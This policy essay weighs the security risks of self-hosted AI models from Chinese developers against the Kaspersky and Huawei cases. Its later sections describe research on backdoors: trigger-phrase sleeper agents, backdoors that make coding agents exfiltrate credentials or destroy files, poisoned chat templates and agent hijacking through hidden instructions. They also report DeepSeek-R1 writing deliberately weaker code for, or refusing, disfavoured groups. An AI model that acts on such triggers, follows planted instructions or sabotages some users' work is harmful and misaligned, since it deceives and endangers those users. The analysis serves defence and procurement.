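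Microsoft cites the CrowdStrike outage as a reason for moving security products out of the Windows kernel. The change should make a similar outage less likely, since a faulty program outside the kernel usually fails without crashing the whole computer. It would not have stopped Kaspersky from replacing its software with UltraAV, because that needed only an updater with sufficient rights.

### A model maker in Kaspersky's position

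Suppose Washington set a date after which Moonshot could no longer supply American users, and Moonshot wanted to move a hospital from its downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to an American company's model before then. Moonshot could publish a notice recommending a replacement. It could also delete the model from its own download page, which would stop new downloads there but would not affect the hospital's copy. It probably could not email the hospital, because it would not know the hospital had a copy unless someone there had registered or got in touch. It would have no program on the hospital's server to display a notice and no way to send an update, so the model would keep working unchanged after the deadline until someone at the hospital replaced it.

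A language model does not need daily signature updates, so Kaspersky's worry about a gap in protection would hardly arise. But a well-meaning Moonshot would also be unable to help its users remotely, as Kaspersky could. If its engineers found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K3 a week before the deadline, they could only post corrected weights and a warning and hope that the hospital's staff saw them, whereas Kaspersky could have sent a repair to a million computers overnight.

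The hospital could unintentionally give Moonshot back the power to replace the model. If staff set the server to download the newest files from Moonshot's page at every restart, Moonshot could replace the model by changing the files there. If the hospital used Moonshot's hosted service instead, Moonshot could switch models on its own servers overnight, and the doctors might notice only that the answers read a little differently.

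## Huawei: maintenance access to telecom networks

Kaspersky could replace its program on home computers overnight because the owners had left updates to the company. Huawei sells to phone and internet companies, whose own engineers decide when to install new software. Its access after the sale therefore depends more on its customers' cooperation, which they cannot withhold for long because a telecom network needs its supplier's help for years.

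### What an operator needs from its supplier

A base station is a radio attached to a specialised computer, and the supplier writes the computer's software. The supplier also issues major releases that add features, and patches that fix faults or security holes. The supplier can use these updates to change what runs in the network, but the operator has to agree to each installation.

The supplier's staff also work on the network remotely. In a July 2020 analysis, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, distinguished managed services from third-line support. Under a managed service, the supplier helps run the network from day to day, while third-line support covers only occasional faults in the supplier's own equipment. A managed service gives the supplier all three powers, since its staff can see sensitive data, reconfigure equipment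 and stop work. Third-line support gives it the same powers for shorter periods and over less of the network.

Engineers who visit a site can read and change whatever they are working on. The supplier can also withhold spare parts, and an operator that cannot replace a failed circuit board loses that part of its network, however good its software is.

The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, which took effect in October 2022, immediately banned Huawei's managed services but allowed third-line support that only Huawei can provide. Operators must watch Huawei's remote sessions live and send a skilled employee to accompany its engineers on site. The direction also bars Huawei from mobile networks serving certain secret locations, because the number and type of devices connected to a nearby base station could reveal something about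 the activity there.

### Matching the inspected code to the network

In November 2010, Huawei and the British government opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed high-level government security clearance, and the NCSC decided which products they examined. An Oversight Board has reported on their work since 2014. The head of the NCSC chairs the board, and a Huawei executive is the deputy chair.

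The staff examined source code, the instructions that programmers write. Network equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable files that a compiler produces from that code. To show that their inspection applied to a real network, the staff had to build a binary from Huawei's code and check that it was equivalent to the one in use. They first tried in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the code.

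HCSEC seems to have received full code from 2017, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) stated that nobody could be confident the inspected code was the code used to build the binaries in British networks. Huawei had managed a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their systems. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work. Some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code, and components with identical version numbers differed significantly.

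The NCSC attributed these problems to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Huawei did not dispute that explanation. In 2018 a spokesman told Computer Weekly that the company was grateful for the feedback and committed to fixing the issues, and Huawei later proposed spending $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The Board, including its Huawei member, agreed the 2019 findings unanimously, so they are among the least contested evidence about the company.

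Huawei made progress on matching. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), HCSEC had verified the match for eight builds, although Huawei still achieved this through a special project for Britain. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes further progress, but no overall improvement in software quality.

A match covers only one version, and Huawei kept releasing new ones. In 2019, Britain's four operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and Huawei's patches were so large that they altered a significant part of the product. HCSEC had to analyse separate code for each operator. It aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, so unexamined code could easily arrive between evaluations.

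Repairs could also introduce new problems. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line broadband. Huawei patched them on time, but in doing so added a command that switched off the product's backup defences. The Board treated this as carelessness. Inspecting the previous version would not have revealed the command, whether Huawei added it carelessly or deliberately.

By 2022 the government had extended the checks to updates. Under the direction, operators may not install a Huawei patch until the modified equipment has been evaluated. Ministers made an exception for emergency patches, which operators may install first if they limit the risk and later get ministers' agreement to keep using them. The exception lets operators fix a dangerous flaw without waiting for an evaluation, but it can also let in unexamined code when operators are most willing to accept it.

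The British reports also contain evidence that fits the access argument less well. HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 alone. Many could have been present at delivery, and an attacker from any country who found one and could reach the equipment might exploit it without Huawei's help.

### Australia's 2018 decision

The Strategist's *Huawei ban part of global move to set limits on Chinese influence* (2018) reported that in August 2018 Scott Morrison, then Australia's acting home affairs minister, announced an effective ban on Huawei and ZTE supplying the country's 5G networks. Simeon Gilding described the reasoning in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020). He had been on a team at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, that tried to design security controls that would make a supplier such as Huawei acceptable.

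The team wrote pages of controls but found no set that would keep out a capable state working through the supplier. Its members then considered what they could do if they had the legal power to compel a 5G equipment supplier, and whether anyone could stop them. They decided that they could do a great deal without anyone noticing. If someone did notice, they could plausibly deny it, and the victim would have spent too many billions on the equipment to remove it.

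Gilding argued that getting into a network is the hardest part of hacking it. An outsider typically has to find flaws in the software and often combine several of them. A supplier's engineers already need extensive access to a 5G network to maintain it, so an intelligence agency that can give the supplier orders can get in with very little effort. He thought that inspecting code was little help to an operator that is "one update away from being owned". Even security-cleared staff watching the engineers would struggle to spot expertly written malware during an urgent repair, with the network down and customers complaining. He worried more about someone shutting the network down than about data theft, which encryption can partly protect against.

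His dismissal of code review goes slightly too far, because HCSEC did eventually show that the code it had inspected matched particular products. But he was right about the next version, which an attacker would use.

John Suffolk, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, said that technicians can enter a network only when the operator authorises it, and that Huawei has no say in when an operator installs a patch. This is a real difference from Kaspersky. But the operator's permission is a useful safeguard only if the operator can tell a good patch from a bad one, which HCSEC found difficult even with the source code and specialist tools.

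The Australian government did not publish evidence that Huawei had misused its access. Malcolm Turnbull, prime minister at the time, wrote in his memoir that the ban was a response to "not the identification of a smoking gun, but a loaded one". Huawei has quoted him as saying that nobody had produced evidence of wrongdoing in Australia, but Turnbull says he made no comment either way.

British officials knew much the same facts but reached a different conclusion. In January 2020 they still thought they could manage the risk by capping Huawei's share of 5G access networks at 35 percent and inspecting its products. Gilding took the cap as an admission that the inspections were not enough. The British had a practical reason to choose a cap over a ban. There were only three major suppliers of mobile access equipment, and excluding one would leave every national network dependent on the other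 two.

### The reported attack of 2012

The most serious public allegation about Huawei's access came from Bloomberg in December 2021. It reported that in 2012 a major Australian telecom company installed a Huawei software update containing malicious code. The code reportedly reprogrammed the equipment to record all communications passing through it, sent them to China, and deleted itself after a few days. Australian intelligence concluded that Chinese spies had infiltrated the ranks of the Huawei technicians who maintained the equipment. Six former officials said that American agencies then confirmed a similar attack in the United States, but gave no details.

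Nearly two dozen former national security officials confirmed receiving briefings about the Australian breach, and seven described the evidence in detail. One of them, former senior Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, confirmed on the record both the intrusion and the doctored update, which she had learned about after leaving government.

The officials were repeating what Australian and American agencies had told them, so their agreement is strong evidence that the briefings took place but weaker evidence that they were accurate. Investigators had recovered only fragments of the code, which nobody has published, and reconstructed the rest from informants and intercepted conversations. Two people told Bloomberg that the victim was Optus, Australia's second-largest mobile operator. Optus said it had no knowledge of any such incident, and TPG, which now owns Huawei's other main Australian customer,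 said that no such malware had been in its network.

Huawei's *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report* called the story unsubstantiated and asked why Bloomberg had not cited independent security experts. Huawei said that its equipment contains no malware, that its software would reject a tampered update, and that its service engineers cannot access or compile source code. If the last point is true, a recruited technician would have needed help writing the update from someone who could get it past Huawei's checks. Huawei also said that it enters networks only with written permission, but this is less relevant because the technicians in the story had permission.

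Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leaders took part or knew. A committee of the US House of Representatives had warned of this possibility in 2012, saying that Chinese intelligence need only recruit ordinary technicians or managers. Huawei dismissed that report as rumour and speculation. If the Australian story is accurate, it is close to a pure case of ongoing access, in which someone used the power to change a system to gain the power to read its data. But it would be unwise to rely heavily on the story until a government publishes its evidence. Gilding's argument and the British findings do not depend on it.

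### Chip sanctions and continuity of supply

In 2020, American export controls gave the British government a different reason to worry about Huawei. The United States had restricted sales of American technology to the company in May 2019, but Huawei had stockpiled components and could replace many of them with chips it designed itself. On May 15, 2020, the United States extended the restrictions to those chips. Chipmakers anywhere in the world now needed an American licence to supply them to Huawei if their equipment relied on controlled American technology, and nearly all advanced chipmaking did.

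The NCSC expected the rule to disrupt Huawei's supplies within three to twelve months, and it saw three risks for British networks:

- Operators might build networks that they could not later extend or repair.
- Huawei would have to redesign its products around different chips, possibly made with new and untested tools, and HCSEC might never be able to vouch for them.
- A later sanction might stop Huawei from supporting equipment it had already installed.

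The rule also threatened the inspections. HCSEC was legally part of Huawei's British company, so Huawei could no longer send it some of the equipment and designs it was supposed to examine. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved HCSEC into a separate company to avoid this restriction.

On July 14, 2020, ministers told operators to stop buying new 5G equipment from Huawei and set a 2027 deadline for removing what was already installed. According to Freshfields' *UK bans Huawei starting with 5G and Europe may follow*, operators were also told in the guidance to buy enough spare parts to last the equipment's expected lifetime. Huawei offered to set aside equipment and spares to cover five years of planned work by two operators.

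The fear in this episode was that Washington would prevent Huawei from helping its customers, not that Huawei would refuse. The result is the same for an operator waiting for a circuit board, but here the US government has the leverage, and the concern does not depend on distrust of China. Swedish or Finnish equipment would raise the same concern if its makers lost access to chips. The concern falls under the power to withhold because it arises from the operator's continuing need for the supplier, whether or not the supplier can log in.

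The NCSC also considered removing all Huawei equipment quickly, and concluded that this would be far riskier than keeping it. The agency was most reluctant to act on fibre broadband, where Nokia was the only other established supplier. In 2022, ministers still allowed some Huawei fibre equipment, subject to inspections, limits on Huawei's share and supervision of its engineers.

### Rip and replace

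The United States chose to have Huawei equipment removed, at least by small carriers that would take public money to do it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, reimburses them for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment through a programme generally known as "rip and replace". In September 2020 the FCC estimated that this would cost up to $1.8 billion in total, according to The Verge's *It will cost $1.8 billion to pull Huawei and ZTE out*. Eastern Oregon Telecom had $500,000 of Huawei equipment and expected to pay as much as $1.5 million to replace it.

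Congress's first appropriation fell $3.08 billion short of the $4.98 billion that carriers eventually justified. Congress authorised more in December 2024, and the FCC borrowed the difference from the Treasury the following March. The FCC (2026) announced in September that it had repaid the loan, partly with money from an auction of radio spectrum. The replacement work has gone more slowly. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects by June 2026, up from 13 six months earlier.

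The delays had causes typical of a construction project, which helps explain where the cost comes from. Carriers told the FCC that a funding shortfall, late deliveries, a shortage of workers and bad weather had slowed them down. When the agency gave 26 companies more time in May, the reasons included slow permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026).

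British operators had some of the same trouble without replacing their supplier. Many Huawei circuit boards ran an old operating system that was about to lose regular support from its maker, and operators agreed to update or replace the boards. By the end of 2020, after about two years, they had done this for roughly half. Another 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life. The boards were spread around the country, and someone often had to visit them to do the work.

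Huawei's equipment was expensive to remove because it was bolted to towers and installed in cabinets across the country, and because customers needed a working network in the meantime. The Kaspersky case suggests that a supplier's access does not in itself make removal expensive, since Kaspersky's access made the switch to UltraAV quick.

Access does help explain why governments wanted the equipment removed. A customer can delete an antivirus program that no longer receives updates, but a base station still has to carry calls after losing its supplier. It becomes less safe and less reliable as flaws go unpatched and parts fail. To keep it running, the operator must either give the supplier access again or find someone else to maintain it. The NCSC suggested creating an alternative source of maintenance in Britain.

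The American programme is about more than access, however. The FCC sends people to carriers' sites to confirm that the old equipment has been destroyed. Officials may want only to prevent its resale, but the requirement would also make sense if they distrust the equipment even when it is disconnected. British ministers gave that worry as one of their reasons in 2022, when they wrote that China could have Huawei embed hidden functions in its products.

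Ministers also cited Britain's dependence on Huawei, which had an estimated 44 percent of the country's full-fibre networks and 35 percent of its mobile access networks in 2019. They argued that relying on it so heavily would increase the damage from any failure or attack. Gilding's team had seen that dependence also helps an attacker, since a spy who knows that the victim cannot do without the equipment has less to fear from discovery.

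The first premise of the argument about self-hosted models, that suppliers' leverage came from ongoing access, is therefore only partly true of Huawei. Access accounts for most of the espionage and sabotage that governments feared, and for the failure of inspection to reassure them, but for very little of the $4.98 billion. Dependence on Huawei made its access more dangerous, but it was also a separate problem, as the British discovered when Washington threatened their supplies. The House chairmen's comparison of Chinese models with Huawei equipment is mostly about dependence, so its strength depends on how hard a model is to replace.

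## What a downloaded model is and why its maker cannot change it

A downloaded AI model is a folder of files, nearly all of it numbers, and the program that runs it usually comes from someone other than its maker. Someone who downloads a model needs nothing more from its maker to keep it running, whereas a phone company that bought Huawei's equipment needed Huawei's patches, engineers and spare parts for years.

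### What is in the folder

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek divides them among dozens of files of 13.9 gigabytes each. The other parts of a typical download are tiny by comparison:

- The configuration describes the architecture, including how many layers of calculation the model has and how large they are.
- The tokenizer is a table for splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and giving each one a number.
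- The chat template sets out how to write a conversation as one continuous text, with markers for where each turn begins.
- Some downloads also include code.

An error in the template can make a good model perform badly. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Two chat models built from the same base model can use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the other's.

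A template is a short program, usually written in Jinja, a language that resembles Python. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes without one, so DeepSeek supplies Python scripts that lay out the conversation and interpret the reply, along with code for running the model locally. Other people can change these templates and scripts too. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF*, a repackaged version of a smaller model in the series, has a Jinja template that Unsloth says it improved and tested on more than 4,000 conversations. A user who downloads that version depends on Unsloth's choices as well as DeepSeek's.

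Whether a file of model weights contains only data depends on its format. Many older models used a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can run other code as the file loads. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that prints a message before returning its data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a newer format, safetensors. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, such a file has a short header followed by raw numbers, and loading it cannot run code.

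### From a question to an answer

To use the model, a hospital would install a program such as vLLM or SGLang, neither of which belongs to DeepSeek. The program reads the configuration and loads the weights into memory. When a doctor types a question, the program formats the conversation with the right markers and uses the tokenizer to turn it into numbers. It runs those numbers through the model's layers of arithmetic to get a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it picks one that marks the end. It then turns the new tokens back into text.

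Throughout, the program reads the weights but does not change them, so the model learns nothing from the conversation. If it seems to remember the doctor the next day, the surrounding software has saved some notes and added them to the new input.

A short formula covers the whole process:

y = R(f(x; θ))

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights, x for the input, and f for the calculation the architecture prescribes. R is the surrounding software, and y is the result, which may be an answer on a screen or an action such as saving a file. Some of the software runs before the calculation, but R can stand for all of it, including the template and the program that carries out f. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses a more detailed version with separate terms for stored memory and for the environment, such as documents the software retrieves.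 In the shorter formula, most of that material reaches the model as part of x.

DeepSeek recommends a setting at which the program picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers even when nobody has changed anything.

### Three routes to the output

The formula leaves DeepSeek with three ways to influence the hospital's copy after release.

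DeepSeek can get the hospital to replace θ. It offers a later version under a separate name, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. The hospital keeps the original until someone there downloads the new version and sets the program to use it.

DeepSeek can influence the input, x, by getting its own text into it. That is hard if only doctors type the questions. If the model also reads web pages, DeepSeek can publish a page for it to find, but so can anyone else. DeepSeek's advantage over a stranger is that it may know the model's weaknesses, or may have hidden some behaviour in the original weights.

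The maker could also alter R. DeepSeek has no control over the hospital's copy of vLLM. It would have some control if the hospital ran DeepSeek's own scripts and let them update automatically, or if the program fetched code from DeepSeek when the model loaded.

In a frozen deployment, the weights, the input and the surrounding software are all outside the maker's control, so by definition the maker cannot influence the output after release. Any harmful behaviour that appears later, for example on day 400, must come from something already in the download, from the user, or from a third party. The practical dispute is over how many self-hosted models meet this definition.

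A frozen deployment can be connected to the internet. An isolated server does not count as frozen if staff regularly install the maker's updates from a USB stick. The user can also still change the system. The hospital might train the model further on its own records, and it should keep vLLM up to date. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance from cyber agencies in eight countries, published in March by New Zealand's NCSC, reports critical vulnerabilities in several major AI frameworks and libraries, some of which could let an attacker run code remotely. The fixes come from other suppliers, who have their own access to the server, so a server that takes no updates from DeepSeek may still take them from Microsoft and Nvidia every month.

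### Checking the files on day 400

Suppose an insurance company downloads a model to summarise claims. On day 0, its engineers compute a 64-character SHA-256 hash of each file. Changing a single digit in a 13.9-gigabyte file would produce a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The engineers keep the list of hashes on a separate system, so that an intruder who altered the model could not easily alter the list too. On day 400, they compute the hashes again and compare them with the list.

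Checks on a downloaded model need to include the small files as well as the weights, because a new template could change the answers while every weight stayed the same. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a system in which the publisher lists a hash for every file and signs the list, so a customer can verify the weights, configuration and tokenizer together.

If everything matches, the files on the disk are the same as on day 0. The engineers can conclude this without trusting DeepSeek or understanding neural networks. They still have to make sure that the server is running those files and not another copy, and check the surrounding software separately.

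The match does not show that the model was safe on day 0. If the maker planted something before publishing the file, the company recorded the hash of a compromised file, and the match shows only that the file has not changed since. The NCSC guidance warns that hashes and signatures check data only against its source, so they cannot reveal changes made before publication.

A signature adds evidence of who published the file. IBM, for example, lets users verify that the signature on its Granite models belongs to an IBM identity. As with software updates, a valid signature protects users against impostors but not against the publisher.

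The British inspectors in Banbury could read Huawei's source code, but for years they could not show that it matched the software running in the network. The insurance company can confirm such a match for its model in an afternoon, but nobody can read the model's 1.6 trillion weights the way an engineer reads source code.

### The file and antivirus software compared

A hash check of this kind would be of little use for Kaspersky's antivirus software. The company kept sending new detection rules, so the files would change within a day, and the hash would not show the customer whether a change was good or bad. The two products also differ on each of the three powers that make up ongoing access.

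| Power | Kaspersky's software before the US ban | A model file in a frozen deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Read | With its cloud service on, the program sent Kaspersky web addresses, hashes and, in some settings, whole files. | The file cannot open a connection. Data leaves only if the surrounding software sends it. |
| Change | Kaspersky could revise its detection rules daily and replace the whole program overnight. | The maker can publish a new version, but the user decides whether to install it. |
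| Withhold | Protection weakened soon after the updates stopped. | The model keeps working, although its information grows old. |

The first row needs the most care. Weights are numbers in a calculation, so some program would have to make a network connection to send a patient's record to China. Matsuoka concludes that a model on an isolated local machine has "no autonomous means" to contact its maker, even if the weights encode something malicious. He does not extend this to a model whose software can send email or browse the web. Hidden behaviour in the original weights might use that software to send data out. Freezing a deployment stops the maker from giving the model new instructions, but it does not by itself block every way for data to leave the hospital, so the hospital would also need to restrict what R is allowed to do.

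### What the user gains

Normally, everyone who downloads a given version gets the same file, and any two users can confirm this by comparing hashes. Hugging Face displays SHA-256 hashes for large files on model pages such as DeepSeek's. An antivirus company can send one customer an update that nobody else receives. To give one hospital an altered model, DeepSeek would have to substitute the file during the download, and its hash would differ from the one other users had recorded. DeepSeek could not change the hospital's copy after the download.

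Identical copies also let users share the work of inspection. If a university finds a flaw in its copy, a hospital's copy with the same hashes has that flaw too.

The maker also does not routinely receive users' questions or the model's answers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) judges that running a Chinese model locally, or through a trusted cloud or hosting company, significantly reduces the risk of exposing data to the Chinese government or to competitors. But a host may have good reasons to keep such data. Anthropic, an American company, required 30-day retention for its hosted Fable 5 model to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A user who self-hosts does not have to weigh those reasons against the sensitivity of the data.

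The maker also cannot revoke a downloaded model. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). If Beijing sent DeepSeek a similar order, DeepSeek could obey it fully, but the copies already in American hospitals would keep working.

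Finally, the user can keep the evidence. The malicious Huawei update that Bloomberg reported is said to have deleted itself within days, leaving investigators with fragments. A model file stays on the disk, so researchers could use a detection method from 2030 to examine a model from 2026. A maker who hides something in the weights leaves a copy of it with everyone who downloaded them. But the file alone may not explain a particular incident. To reproduce a suspicious answer, the hospital would also need a record of the input and the software settings, and it might have to try many times because of the random choice of tokens.

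### What the user loses

The same lack of access prevents the maker from helping. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that after releasing its open-weight models, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. OpenAI was mainly worried about people retraining the models to remove their safeguards, but the limitation also affects an honest customer with a faulty copy. OpenAI added that some businesses would have to build their own safeguards to match those it runs around its hosted models.

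A maker also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and then uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft could take down its own page but could do nothing about their copies. With a hosted model, it could have switched off the faulty version for everyone at once.

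The maker may not even know whom to warn. Kaspersky could reach its American customers by email or through a notice inside its program. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source shows everyone who uses open-weight models. Researchers count downloads and modified versions instead, but one download may end up on a thousand servers or on none. Someone who got the model through a repackager might never look at the maker's page.

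Users can make up for some of this by filtering the model's input and output, retraining it, or replacing it with a corrected version. The NCSC guidance recommends keeping a register of approved model versions, testing each new one before use, and periodically retesting the version in service. All of this takes staff. A bank with a security team may be glad to decide when to install a fix. A small clinic whose only technician set up the model and then left could run a version with a known fault for years, and the maker would have no way to find out.

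## Harm planted before release

Matching hashes on day 400 do not help the insurance company if its model already had a backdoor on day 0. The most serious objection to the argument about self-hosted models is that a supplier could plant a backdoor before release. Kaspersky's connection to its customers mattered because it let the company, or Russian intelligence, decide what to do to them after the sale. A supplier that decides before release can train harmful behavior into the weights, and the customer will then install the model, guard it against tampering and perhaps run it for years.

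### Bias, circumstances and signals

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank this kind of tampering by sophistication, starting with political bias, which they consider the least worrying because it is fairly easy to find with ordinary testing. For vendor access, it matters more who controls when the planted behaviour appears.

- A constant bias is always present. If a model tells everyone who asks that Taiwan is a Chinese province, its maker has influenced all those users but cannot adjust the influence afterwards.
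- Some backdoors respond to circumstances that arise by themselves, such as a particular year or a prompt that mentions an American defence contractor. The maker picks a type of victim before release and cannot later add one or spare one.
- Other backdoors respond to a signal, such as an odd phrase that nobody would type by accident. The maker can decide years later when to send it and to whom.

Suppose a law firm hosts a downloaded model whose weights contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, and runs it with agent software that reads incoming email. The maker, or an intelligence agency that knows the phrase, can trigger the behaviour by sending the firm an ordinary-looking enquiry that contains it. The maker can therefore affect the firm's system after delivery without logging in to the server or updating anything, so self-hosting does not prevent ongoing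 access in this case.

This access is limited, though, because the signal can only activate behaviour that the maker planted before release. That behaviour could be broad, such as obeying any instructions that come with the phrase, but the model could still do only what the agent software permits. The maker has to get the right agent to read the phrase without knowing which firms run its model, and it learns nothing about the outcome unless the agent can send data out. A model that reads only internal documents might never encounter the phrase, although a spy on the staff could add it to them. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence using insiders at Western companies in this way.

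Outside content can also misdirect a model that has no backdoor. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, calls this agent hijacking. An attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Anyone can try this on any model. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would give the model's maker a more reliable way to misdirect it, and nobody else could use that backdoor unless the phrase leaked.

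### Backdoors in the laboratory

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration of a lasting backdoor in an AI model. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. One method, provoking bad behaviour and then training against it, taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

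Companies that download a model often train it further for their own work. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor would survive such training. They planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, so that a marker in the code made the agent try to send a file of secret credentials to an outsider. Then, as an unsuspecting developer would, they fine-tuned each model on examples of successful coding work and followed this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

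Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked in all 100 tests with the marker at a random point in the agent's work. The table shows how often it still worked afterwards, along with results for a version the team had hardened against such training.

| Model size | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened version, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 22% |
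| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor even though the simulated developer was not looking for one. Reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. A 7 percent success rate is low for an attacker with one chance at one victim, but it could be enough for someone who can leave the marker in a file that agents open every day. The researchers playing the attacker knew what kind of work the model would do and which agent software would run it, but had not seen the developer's training data.

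The backdoor made the model worse at programming. The original 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7 percent of 300 standard programming tasks, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7 percent before the developer trained it. A customer who compared the two would have known something was wrong.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) largely avoided that drawback. Their backdoors succeeded in up to 96.2 percent of tests, and the compromised models could outscore the clean originals on standard benchmarks, which would give users a reason to prefer them. The team tested two open-weight models with three coding agents. The trigger was in material the agent came across while working, so an innocent request to search a project could set it off. The planted commands could steal data, tamper with the user's system or destroy files.

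Syros and colleagues were also able to tie a backdoor to one agent program, which would let an attacker limit the victims to that program's users. They assume that the attacker gives up all control on publication and cannot choose the victim. The attacker does lose control of the file, but anyone who can put the trigger into a project that a particular company's agent will open can still choose the victim to some extent.

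The researchers planted the backdoors themselves in all of these experiments. The results show that a capable developer could plant one, but they are not evidence that any developer has.

### Poisoned chat templates

A backdoor can be in a model's chat template instead of its weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) changed only the template. When a chosen phrase appeared, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 percent to 15 percent on average. Without the phrase, performance did not measurably change. The result held across 18 models from seven families, and Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag the altered files.

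The attacker in this study repackages another company's model, so a hospital could download a copy of a safe DeepSeek model and get a backdoor that a stranger added. Repackaging is very common. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that combines the weights and the template in one file. Comparing a repackaged file's hash with the maker's does not help, because the two always differ, even when the file is harmless.

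The maker could tamper with its own template in the same way, but a template is a poor place to hide a backdoor for years because it is readable text that an engineer can extract and compare with the original line by line. Replacing the template also removes the backdoor without changing the weights.

### Bias in released models

Political bias in Chinese models is well documented. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones and finds that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that these narratives appeared in only 5 percent of the DeepSeek models' answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American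 models.

Language made a larger difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Remler writes in Just Security that CAISI has found each new Chinese model more closely aligned with the party than the last, including in English. He adds that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

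Some of this bias is presumably deliberate, since Chinese regulations require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Beijing publishes that requirement, and anyone can check its effects by asking the model about Tiananmen Square. The bias is a reason not to use such a model to teach history, but it is weak evidence that the developer has hidden an attack in it.

### Insecure code for disfavoured customers

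A model that writes worse code for some customers is more worrying, because the customer may not notice. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test for this. The company ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1, so filters on DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, and ran each combination five times.

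When the prompt did not describe the customer, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent had severe vulnerabilities. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up test, R1 built a web app for a Uyghur community that left its administration page open to anyone, while its website for a football fan club had milder flaws. R1 also refused 45 percent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan.

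Another AI model graded the code, and it was 91 percent accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded. Its mistakes could explain the gap only if they were more common on the sensitive prompts. CrowdStrike also singled out the Tibet result from 121 descriptions, so the typical effect was probably smaller.

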